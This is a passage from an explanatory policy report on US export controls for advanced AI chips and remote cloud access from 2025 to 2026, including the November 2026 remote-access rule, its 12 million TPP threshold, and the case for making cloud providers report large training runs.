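Five days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much larger rule that addressed cloud computing through chip export controls. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was an interim final rule, so it took effect while BIS was still collecting comments. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the revocation of Biden's AI order did not affect it.

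The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. BIS said a worldwide requirement would give the government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips. Companies based in the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Britain, could generally still buy chips for use in those places without a licence. BIS would normally refuse licences for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in export rules), which include China. Most other countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, faced limits on quantity.

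BIS set these limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An Nvidia H100 performs almost 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The standard allocation for a country in the last group was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

Data-centre companies could exceed that by becoming validated end users, which are buyers that BIS has vetted in advance and that then need no licence for each shipment. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 partners could apply for a "universal" authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5. It had to distribute its AI computing power within these limits:

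- No more than 25 percent could be outside the United States and the 18 partners.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any single country outside that group.
- An American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

Companies based elsewhere, except in Macau and Country Group D:5, could apply for a "national" authorisation. Each authorised company could install up to 633 million TPP per country at the start of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s), rising to 5.06 billion TPP in 2027 (about 320,000 H100s). BIS chose these limits to keep such clusters about a year behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.

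If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed authorisation. A universal validated end user also had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data centre. BIS would therefore have known in advance where these companies were building large clusters abroad, which it could not have learned from the training reports in the 2024 proposal.

The rule also restricted what some buyers could rent out. To buy chips without a licence, a company in one of the 18 partner countries had to certify that it would not rent enough computing power to train a controlled model to a customer located or based outside the favoured group, unless BIS agreed. A model was generally controlled if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations and its developer had not published the parameters. A French cloud company, for example, could have rented ordinary capacity to a developer from Jakarta,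 but not enough for a frontier training run without BIS's agreement. Once the French company had received chips totalling about 253 million TPP, equivalent to 16,000 H100s, the seller would have had to send the certificate to BIS.

BIS added a warning for American cloud providers to its list of "red flags", the signs that should lead an exporter to ask more questions. It applied when an IaaS provider was going to help train a controlled model for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the favoured group. BIS was concerned that the customer would take the finished parameters abroad, which now required a licence. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to. A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for helping the customer break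 the law.

The red flag would have worked differently from a reporting duty. The previous section's developer from Jakarta wanted to perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in Virginia. Under the 2024 proposal, it could have trained its model and taken it home after its provider had reported the run. Under the Diffusion Rule, the provider would not have had to report the run, but the developer would have needed a licence to take home an unpublished model. BIS would normally have refused one for Indonesia. The developer could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the parameters for anyone to download, because BIS exempted such models, reasoning that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being.

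The rule also covered models trained abroad. If a foreign data centre used controlled American chips to train a controlled model, the model's parameters were subject to US export rules wherever they were sent. A developer that complied would have had to disclose the model only when it applied for a licence to move the parameters, so BIS might not have learned of the training run until it was over.

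### Non-enforcement and the guidance of May 2025

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and US allies. Most of the obligations were not due to apply until 15 May, so companies never had to operate under the system of quotas and certificates.

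The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, however. In January 2026, BIS changed its policy on chip sales to China by rewriting a paragraph that the rule had introduced. Morrison Foerster describes lasting uncertainty about whether companies still had to follow parts of the rule that only restated older guidance. BIS did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026.

BIS also issued guidance in May 2025 on training AI models for Chinese companies. It warned that a supplier might need a licence to provide advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if the supplier knew that the cloud company would use them to train a model for a customer based in China or another Group D:5 country, and that the model was meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A cloud company that already had the chips might also need a licence before it began such work, and so might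 Americans who assisted it.

The guidance interpreted existing controls, with reasoning similar to what BIS had written about weapons work in its 2009 letter. It gave cloud companies a reason to ask Chinese customers what their models were for, but it did not require them to verify customers in a particular way or to report training runs. It largely did not cover ordinary commercial training for Chinese companies.

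### Customer checks as a condition of chip sales to China

In January 2026 customer checks became a condition of some licences to export advanced AI chips to China. BIS had previously refused almost all applications for such sales. On 15 January it began considering applications individually if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Applicants also had to meet conditions on American supply, testing and security, several of which concerned remote customers.

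The regulation requires the applicant to obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and send it to BIS. The procedures must prevent access by military and intelligence users, people working on weapons of mass destruction, and companies on BIS's lists of restricted parties. BIS wrote in its explanation that the buyer would have to use "rigorous" procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users, but the regulation does not include that word. Unlike the 2024 proposal, it also does not specify what identifying information the buyer must collect or how long the buyer must keep records.

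The applicant must also give BIS a list of intended remote IaaS customers located in, or ultimately controlled from, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that the buyer will not give prohibited users access to anything trained on the chips. The buyer must also not transfer a model's parameters to a customer not listed in the licence, or transfer them without permission from BIS.

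If a cloud company in Shanghai wanted to buy 10,000 H200s and rent them to three Chinese AI developers, the American exporter would have to get the developers' names from the cloud company and submit them with its application. BIS would learn who the expected users were before the chips left the United States, earlier than it would have received a training report. But it would not learn which of the three was planning a large training run, how many operations the run would take, or when it would start. The regulation has no procedure for updating the list if a fourth developer signs up a year later, and it does not require the list to include a customer from Indonesia.

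The information also passes through more parties. Under the 2024 proposal, an American provider would have vouched for the truth of its own reports, whereas here an American exporter depends largely on what a buyer in China tells it. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications using methods it considers appropriate. It can refuse further licences if a buyer breaks its promises, but the chips already exported will be in China by then.

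The new policy applied only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still normally refuse. A Chinese company that met the conditions could therefore have a better chance of getting the chips at home than abroad.

On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let Commerce regulate remote access directly.

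### The replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS had promised a successor to the Diffusion Rule, and on 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review. It withdrew the rule on 13 March. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the government as planning to repeal parts of the Diffusion Rule and introduce a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. The blogger did not know why BIS had withdrawn the rule and expected a revised version soon.

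The description of the replacement rule does not mention identity checks or training reports, so it is unclear whether the rule would have required either. The replacement's withdrawal left companies with a Diffusion Rule that BIS had disowned but not repealed, and with separate conditions for chip sales to China.

### From training reports to conditions of sale

The measures differ in who would have had to act, which customers they covered and what the government would have learned.

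| | 2024 proposed rule | AI Diffusion Rule | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | American cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Chip sellers, data-centre companies and cloud providers | Exporters seeking licences for China or Macau, and their buyers |
| Customers of concern | Foreign customers from every country | Mainly customers from outside the United States and 18 partners | Military, weapons-related and listed users, plus remote customers from eight places |
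| What set off the duty | Opening an account or learning of a large training run | Buying chips, renting out frontier-scale capacity or exporting a model | Applying for an export licence |
| What BIS would learn | Who was training a large model, with the run's size and dates | Where large clusters were and who owned them | Who intended to rent the exported chips |
| What became of it | Never took effect as a final rule | BIS declined to enforce it, then repealed most of it | Took effect on 15 January 2026 |

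Conditions of sale have a practical advantage over the reporting duty that BIS proposed in 2024, because they can bind a foreign cloud company that has no American parent but wants American chips. The 2024 proposal would have reached such a company only if the company resold an American provider's service.

However, a condition on exports doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States. If the developer from Jakarta rents 120,000 chips in Virginia today, no measure in the table requires the American provider to verify the developer's identity or report the training run. The 2024 proposal was designed mainly for this kind of rental.

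The next rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again set conditions on chips. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (15 November 2026) announced a measure to stop restricted users from getting around chip controls by renting from data centres in third countries.

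## The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips

In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips outside China, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). BIS then restricted the practice in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

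BIS announced the rule on 16 November. Its press release said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual advance comment period. Companies can still comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

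The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", following an executive order on terminology. The new term does not mean a more capable kind of system, so "advanced SI semiconductors" are advanced AI chips.

### How the licence requirement reaches rented chips

The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. It applies when someone exports covered chips from the United States, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. That person needs a licence if all of these conditions hold:

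- The chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of computing power.
- The computing power is for a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Country Group D:5 or Macau.
- The person making the transfer has "knowledge" of this at the time.

The restriction depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, and the data centre can be in any foreign country, although CyberScoop describes the restriction as one on data centres in arms-embargoed countries. The operator of a data centre in Norway, for example, needs to pay attention to the rule if it has a large customer headquartered in Shanghai.

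Section 744.24 still regulates what happens to the chips, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule in shorthand as treating remote access as an export. BIS narrowed its 2009 and 2014 position on renting but did not abandon it, so the rule still does not cover rentals that involve no controlled chips or rentals of chips that never leave the United States.

Morrison Foerster lists the covered goods by their export classification numbers. The most important are 3A090, which covers advanced chips, and 4A090, which covers computers that contain them. Related entries cover products that would otherwise fall into another category, such as encryption equipment. The control also covers associated software and technology. BIS left out high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package with AI chips.

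Export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. BIS does not allow that exemption here, so a covered American chip remains subject to the rule even if a manufacturer in Taiwan builds it into a server.

"Knowledge" has the same meaning as in the 2024 proposed rule. Suppose a supplier ships 5,000 H100s to an operator in Norway that has only European customers. If nothing suggests that this will change, the supplier does not need a licence under § 744.24.

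A year later, the operator signs a contract to rent all 5,000 chips to a developer in Shanghai. The chips stay where they are, but their use changes, and export law can treat such a change within a foreign country as a transfer. The licence requirement then falls on whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale. BIS can thus regulate a new rental contract between two foreign companies that have bought nothing from an American supplier.

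### The threshold of 12 million TPP

BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips that count. At about 15,800 per Nvidia H100, the threshold corresponds to:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s**

If a customer uses those chips for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak rate, the formula for the size of a run gives:

**760 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

Biden's interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations was more than 40 times as high. A developer with 760 H100s would need over ten years to reach it, and about four years to match the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The BIS limit is therefore far below the size of a frontier cluster.

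The lower limit affects efficient developers such as DeepSeek, which trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips but about the same TPP. A cluster of this size has about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the new threshold. In two months at 40 percent of peak, however, it performs only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A provider abroad would need a licence to offer DeepSeek this cluster today, but a rule that required reports above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered the V3 run.

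Because TPP is a rate, the threshold does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for two years and perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations without crossing it. If the company rented 800 for a month, the data centre would exceed the threshold despite doing much less computing. The number of chips allowed also falls as chips get faster. For a chip with twice the TPP of an H100, the limit would be about 380.

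An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among connected sites, because BIS counts capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company with two such sites, each providing 500 H100s to a Chinese developer, would be over the limit. It is less clear whether the limit would apply if the developer rented 500 chips from each of two unrelated companies and connected them itself. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators of several sites consider whether to separate the capacity they provide to D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. It also sees the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for public comment.

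BIS and the law firm also describe the customers differently. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" from one of the listed countries, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If BIS counts each customer separately, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese developers without a licence. If it adds them together, those rentals would total nearly three times the threshold.

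The count is still easier to apply than the test in the 2024 proposal, which depended on what the customer was training. Under § 744.24, the provider mainly needs to know how many chips the customer can use and where the customer and its parent have their headquarters. The count applies whether the customer is training a new model or running a finished one, because BIS wants to prevent both.

### Checking customers and their owners

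The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

These checks cover more than the test for a licence does. Suppose a Chinese investment fund owns 15 percent of a developer headquartered in Singapore. The data centre's operator should discover the fund's stake, but the stake alone does not make the developer a Chinese-headquartered company or give it a Chinese parent. If a company in Beijing owned the whole developer, the licence requirement would apply despite the Singaporean address. Under the 2024 proposal's 25 percent test, the provider would not have had to identify the fund's owners unless they had substantial control of the developer.

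Access can also be indirect. If a Singaporean reseller rents 2,000 H100s and passes the access on to a company in Shanghai, the data centre is providing computing power to the Shanghai company. An operator that checks only the name on the account might therefore miss a transaction that needs a licence. Whether the operator would have "knowledge" depends on what it learned or chose not to learn. This question has become more pressing since US officials began to suspect the Singaporean company Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips.

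The duty is in effect a know-your-customer requirement, but BIS's summary presents it as part of complying with the licence requirement rather than as a separate programme. The summary does not prescribe a standard set of identity records like the one in the 2024 proposal, and it does not mention yearly certifications to Commerce. A data centre that finds only French and Indian customers does not have to report that information.

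### Licences and the exemption for recommender systems

BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, so the rule does not automatically cut off Chinese companies. A data centre operator can apply to provide them with more than 12 million TPP, and BIS could approve a harmless use or attach conditions to a licence. But BIS says the restrictions are meant to undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models with American chips, so an operator that wants to rent 20,000 chips to a Chinese language-model developer probably has little chance of approval.

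The rule exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, posts or videos a website shows each visitor, from the licence requirement. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption applies only if the customer uses the computing power exclusively for such systems and reporting requirements are met, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). For example, a Chinese online retailer could rent 5,000 H100s in Thailand under the exemption to recommend products to its shoppers, but not if it also used them to train a chatbot.

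In this case, a provider has to know what the customer is doing. It cannot tell from chip counts and billing records whether the customer is training a recommender or a language model, so it has to rely on the customer's assurances or find some way to check the work. For other large customers from China, it can refuse service or apply for a licence without finding out.

### Data centres that already had Chinese customers

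Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue. That is 90 days from 19 November 2026. A separate 30-day clause lets qualifying shipments already in transit reach their destination, by 21 December according to AIAIAI.FYI.

BIS warns that a data centre that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which could, for example, make it harder to buy more American chips. The wording leaves some doubt about whether continuing would itself also break the law. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports from early December that operators with Chinese tenants were already trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

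The legal position of these data centres before 19 November is also in dispute. Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau, even if the chips were going elsewhere. On 31 May 2026, it issued guidance confirming that this requirement remained in force although it was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. A Chinese company could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but US export controls did not stop it from renting them from a Malaysian company, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

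Morrison Foerster objects that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments with remote customers from Country Group D:5 or Macau. A company might contest those assertions by citing the older opinions. An operator could have concluded from the letters of 2009 and 2014 that it was free to rent to a Chinese developer, and built a data centre to do so. If BIS now considers that arrangement illegal from the start, the operator could be investigated over a contract it had good reason to think was lawful. But the letters would not excuse a supplier that knowingly sold chips for a Chinese company's own use without the required licence.

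In its May 2026 guidance, BIS allowed data centres that may have received chips without the necessary licence to keep using them "until further notice". The relief applied to "bona fide operators", a term that BIS did not define, as the law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out in *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items*. The firm thought the relief seemed to protect these operators from a general ban on dealing in illegally exported goods. It also advised them to recheck their obligations when they took on new clients or added capacity. An operator could keep using its existing chips but might still need a licence to expand.

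### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there might reach someone the United States does not want to have them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS will also review these licence applications case by case.

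This requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers and wants only 100 chips. For example, a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to buy H100s for local hospitals. Within weeks, the effects extended to companies without Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not ship servers already on order.

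Chips are exempt from this second requirement if their final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the party shipping or transferring the chips meets certain reporting conditions. The exemption therefore covers chips for the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company.

The reports are due monthly, according to Stan. BIS's summary refers only to "certain reporting requirements" and does not specify whether the reports must describe the chips, the sites or the data centre's customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter, reexporter or transferor files them. A supplier that ships 10,000 chips knows their type and number, who bought them and where it sent them, but would not normally know which developers will rent them over the next few years. Unless BIS requires suppliers to collect that information from the cloud company, the reports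 can help it track chips and perhaps data centres, but not who is training models on them.

The exemption for American companies does not apply to § 744.24. If an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia uses newly imported chips to give a Chinese developer the computing power of 1,000 H100s, the transaction needs a licence, even though the company could otherwise receive those chips without one.

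### Other changes to chip controls

The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. For the chips at issue, BIS restored earlier requirements for several groups of countries with national-security or missile concerns and for the arms-embargoed group. It kept the worldwide reach of the rule that lets it control certain advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

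BIS also deleted the export classification for the parameters of advanced AI models. The Jakarta developer that rents 120,000 chips in Virginia would no longer need a licence under the Diffusion Rule to export its finished model to Indonesia. BIS was not enforcing that requirement, so the repeal mainly removes legal uncertainty.

The rule also affects companies that design their own chips and have factories abroad make them. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to overcome this presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. The change is aimed at companies that might use a foreign factory to obtain their own advanced chips, rather than at cloud customers.

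### How the rule differs from the 2024 proposal

Suppose a developer rents 120,000 H100s, linked in one data centre, for 60 days and makes clear that it is training a model above 10²⁶ operations. Suppose also that Biden's interim definition is still in force and that the chips abroad are new imports. The table below compares what the two sets of rules would require for different customers and data centres.

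| Customer and data centre | 2024 proposed rule | § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer in an American company's data centre in Virginia | The provider identifies the customer and reports the run | No licence, because the chips are not leaving the United States |
| Chinese developer using an American company's Malaysian subsidiary | No direct duty on the subsidiary | Licence |
| Chinese developer using a Malaysian-owned cloud | No duty unless the cloud resells an American service | Licence |
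| French developer in an American company's data centre in Virginia | The provider identifies the customer and reports the run | No licence or report |
| French developer using either Malaysian cloud | No direct duty on the cloud, with the same exception for resellers | No licence or report |

The rules hardly overlap. The new rule's reach depends on where the chips are, so it can cover both American providers' foreign subsidiaries and their foreign-owned competitors, but it does not restrict a Chinese developer that rents chips in Virginia. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

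The rules also give the government different information. A report under the 2024 proposal would have described a particular training run and the customer behind it. An application under § 744.24 must concern a particular transfer or use of chips, and BIS can ask who the customer is before deciding. BIS can learn about the customer's access to computing power before training starts, but it cannot tell from the amount of computing power alone whether the customer intends to train one large model or many small ones. If a data centre turns a Chinese customer away instead of applying, BIS may learn nothing about that customer's plans.

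Section 744.24 requires no reports on customers from most of the world. A French, Indian or Emirati company can train a model of any size on chips abroad without its provider reporting the run under that section, as long as the company has no parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The chips may still need a licence because of their destination. Chips bound for the United Arab Emirates do, because the country is in one of the groups for which BIS restored the earlier requirements. BIS could attach conditions to such a licence, perhaps including reports on who uses the chips. But an Emirati developer that rents 120,000 chips in France could complete a training run above 10²⁶ operations without anyone having to report it to the US government under § 744.24.

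## The case for making cloud providers report large training runs

The November 2026 rule leaves most foreign customers' training runs unreported, which supporters of reporting duties think is dangerous whatever the customer's nationality. Egan and Heim made the case for reporting in October 2023, the month Biden signed his AI order. They wrote that "increased visibility of advanced AI cloud compute is an essential prerequisite to effective action", whether the government then bans some customers or only monitors them.

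Supporters of a reporting requirement point out that frontier training takes a large, measurable amount of computing power, which few companies can supply. Those companies already know much of what a report would contain, and a report costs little compared with the training run itself. Without reports, the government may not find out about a dangerous project in time to act.

### Why ask the cloud provider

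Computing power is easier to track than the other things a developer needs, because chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) contrasts computing power with know-how, which a government can hardly track. DeepSeek released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, which performed about as well. DeepSeek may have trained R1 on o1's answers, or picked up ideas from conversations at parties in Silicon Valley.

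R1 also took much less computing power than comparable Western models, which could weaken the case for reporting. Egan replies that following others takes less computing power than leading. The computing power needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months, but each advance at the frontier still takes more than the last. The case for reporting is therefore stronger for developers at the frontier than for those a year or two behind. The case also assumes that frontier developers will keep using large clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that many proposals make this assumption, although newer methods have made it more feasible to spread a run over scattered hardware.

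Egan and Heim expected only a few US companies to be affected, and named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as leading providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that each provider typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator could learn about many developers from a few companies. For training outside the US, this advantage depends on how much of the computing capacity there is controlled by American companies.

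Providers would not have to collect much new information. They already bill by the chip-hour, and a customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to request them in advance and negotiate with sales staff. The customer will also already have details of its owners, because its bank asks for them. Egan and Heim stress that a provider can count chip-hours without looking at the customer's code or data. Reporting would still depend on the count being good enough to identify a training run and on the ownership details being true.

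A provider's records also give the government a second source of information about training runs. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, officials often rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and those companies have growing reasons to obscure the facts. If a developer understates the size of a run, the provider can contradict it. This check is weaker when the provider and developer are closely tied, as Microsoft and OpenAI were when the paper appeared, because both gain from fast progress and may collude on false reports. The paper recommends extra outside scrutiny in such cases.

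### What a report would cost

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. BIS's higher estimate of the cost of complying with its 2024 proposal averaged about $93,000 per firm, less than 0.2 percent of GPT-4's estimated training cost. A large cloud company would probably pay more than the average, which includes many small resellers, but it would also have more large customers to spread the cost over.

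Banking is a less encouraging precedent. Egan and Heim report that American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion to comply with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect cloud checks to be far cheaper because very few customers train frontier models. They think most customers will use either far less computing power than the threshold or clearly more, so providers will have few borderline cases to investigate.

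That reply applies only to a scheme with a high threshold, and the identity checks in the 2024 proposal had no threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* sets that broader duty aside, noting complaints that it would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. A supporter of reports on frontier training can therefore agree with much of the criticism of the 2024 proposal.

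### What the government does not know

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) shows how little outsiders can find out without reports from cloud providers. King tried to estimate how much AI computing power Chinese companies were renting worldwide. For the lower bound, King added up rentals known from press reports and other public sources and got the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. For the upper bound, King took all the chips sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted those not available to rent commercially, which left about 9 million.

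The upper figure is 13 times the lower one. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000, which would still increase China's computing power by more than 60 percent. As far as King knows, cloud companies do not give the US government these figures, if they track them at all.

Egan and Heim argue that better information would let officials spot a sudden advance early, know which developers to talk to about risks, and restrict particular customers instead of whole countries. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that providers' records could help establish who built a system and who is liable for the damage after an accident or attack. It compares these records to the data that banks and telephone companies keep for investigators.

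Officials could not tell from a report whether a model is dangerous, though, and someone in government has to be able to act on the report. Egan and Heim want a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme and build expertise. They also concede that reports would miss some dangerous models, since certain specialised models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons need little computing power.

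### How Egan and Heim's scheme would work

The scheme would apply to customers who use more than a set number of operations. In October 2023, Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used for models such as GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of developers. Two months later, in a comment to BIS titled *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, they supported Biden's higher figure of 10²⁶ operations, reasoning that it would leave out existing models but cover the next generation.

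Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, and a fixed threshold would miss it. But they would raise the threshold if society became better at coping with such models.

A provider would normally identify a large customer while negotiating the contract. If the customer's needs were uncertain, the provider would keep a running count of the customer's operations and issue warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer that rented 60,000 H100s and used them at 40 percent of their peak rate would get the first warning after about 24 days and the second after 39. It would cross the threshold on day 49, and the provider would cut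 off access if the developer had not passed the checks by then.

A developer could cross the threshold without doing a training run that large. Egan and Heim point out that developers also use chips for experiments and repeated attempts, so their total use may be two to four times that of the training run. A developer that has used 10²⁶ operations may have used only a quarter to a half of them in the training run itself.

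The identity check would be more thorough than the one in the 2024 proposal. The provider would collect the names of directors, senior managers and board members, and the nationality, date of birth and home address of each key person and beneficial owner. It would check these against government registers. It would also ask what the customer wanted the computing power for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. It would then watch for use that did not match the answers.

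Providers would then report customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest these possible criteria:

- a place on a US sanctions or export-control list
- strong links to a country of concern, for example through owners, directors or large flows of data
- unclear sources of funding
- a request for far more computing power than developers typically use for the most advanced models

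The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report every covered run by a foreign customer. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider could keep the details to itself if a British company trained an ordinary frontier model, but would report a request from the same company for ten times the computing power of any earlier model. Their scheme therefore gives the government less information about routine frontier training, but draws its attention to unusual cases. The government would need the broader duty to learn about every large run.

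In their comment to BIS, Heim and Egan also proposed that providers tell Commerce every six months how much computing power customers in each region had contracted for, so that it could monitor smaller customers in aggregate. A sudden rise in small rentals from China, for example, might mean that developers were splitting up large runs, or moving minor tasks abroad to free their own chips for training. These figures would also have narrowed King's range, at least for American providers.

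### Customers who split their runs

A developer could try to stay below the threshold by using several providers. For example, it could rent 60,000 H100s from each of three companies in turn, for 20 days each, and move the partly trained model from one to the next. Each company would count about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to trigger even the first warning, but the whole run would exceed 10²⁶. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main limitation of providers' records, which don't combine use across companies or cover computers that developers own.

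*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers also track how fast customers use computing power. All three companies would then notice that the developer was on pace to reach the threshold in seven weeks, even though it left after three weeks. Egan and Heim also recommend that providers compare lists of customers nearing the threshold. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets companies find the names that appear on more than one list without revealing the others. Sharing customer data with competitors may violate antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what sharing is allowed.

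They still expect some cheating, so they propose spot checks, substantial fines and rewards for employees who report violations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls for governments to be able to pause AI development, goes further by proposing that large providers log access under each customer's identity. It also suggests strengthening this with chips that automatically report large-scale use.

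### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* extends the scheme from finding out about training runs to enforcing rules on them. It gives providers four roles and assesses how well they could perform each with 2024 technology.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Help protect models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunistic thieves, but not against expert and well-funded ones |
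| Record-keeper | Keep data on customers and their use of computing power | Highly feasible |
| Verifier | Check who the customer is, whether it is training a model, and how many operations it uses | Likely feasible for large runs, but checking training data or safety tests would require access to the customer's code or data |
| Enforcer | Restrict or end a customer's access | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not for one particular model without such access |

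A verifier both records what the customer says and checks it. For example, a developer might state that it will train five small models rather than one large one, which would put it below a reporting threshold. The provider would compare this with how the developer used the chips and flag any mismatch for investigation. The paper likens some of these checks to selective tax audits, since the provider could examine a customer more closely when the government has reason to suspect that customer.

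The provider could also enforce a duty that falls on the developer by withholding the chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government of its planned run. The government would then always hear about the run before it began.

The paper proposes extending record keeping to American developers, because a model trained by an American company can be just as dangerous. Biden's order relied on those developers to report their own runs and did not specify how to verify compliance. Emergency powers over foreign transactions would not be enough, so Congress would probably have to pass new legislation, according to the paper.

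### Why rent chips instead of selling them

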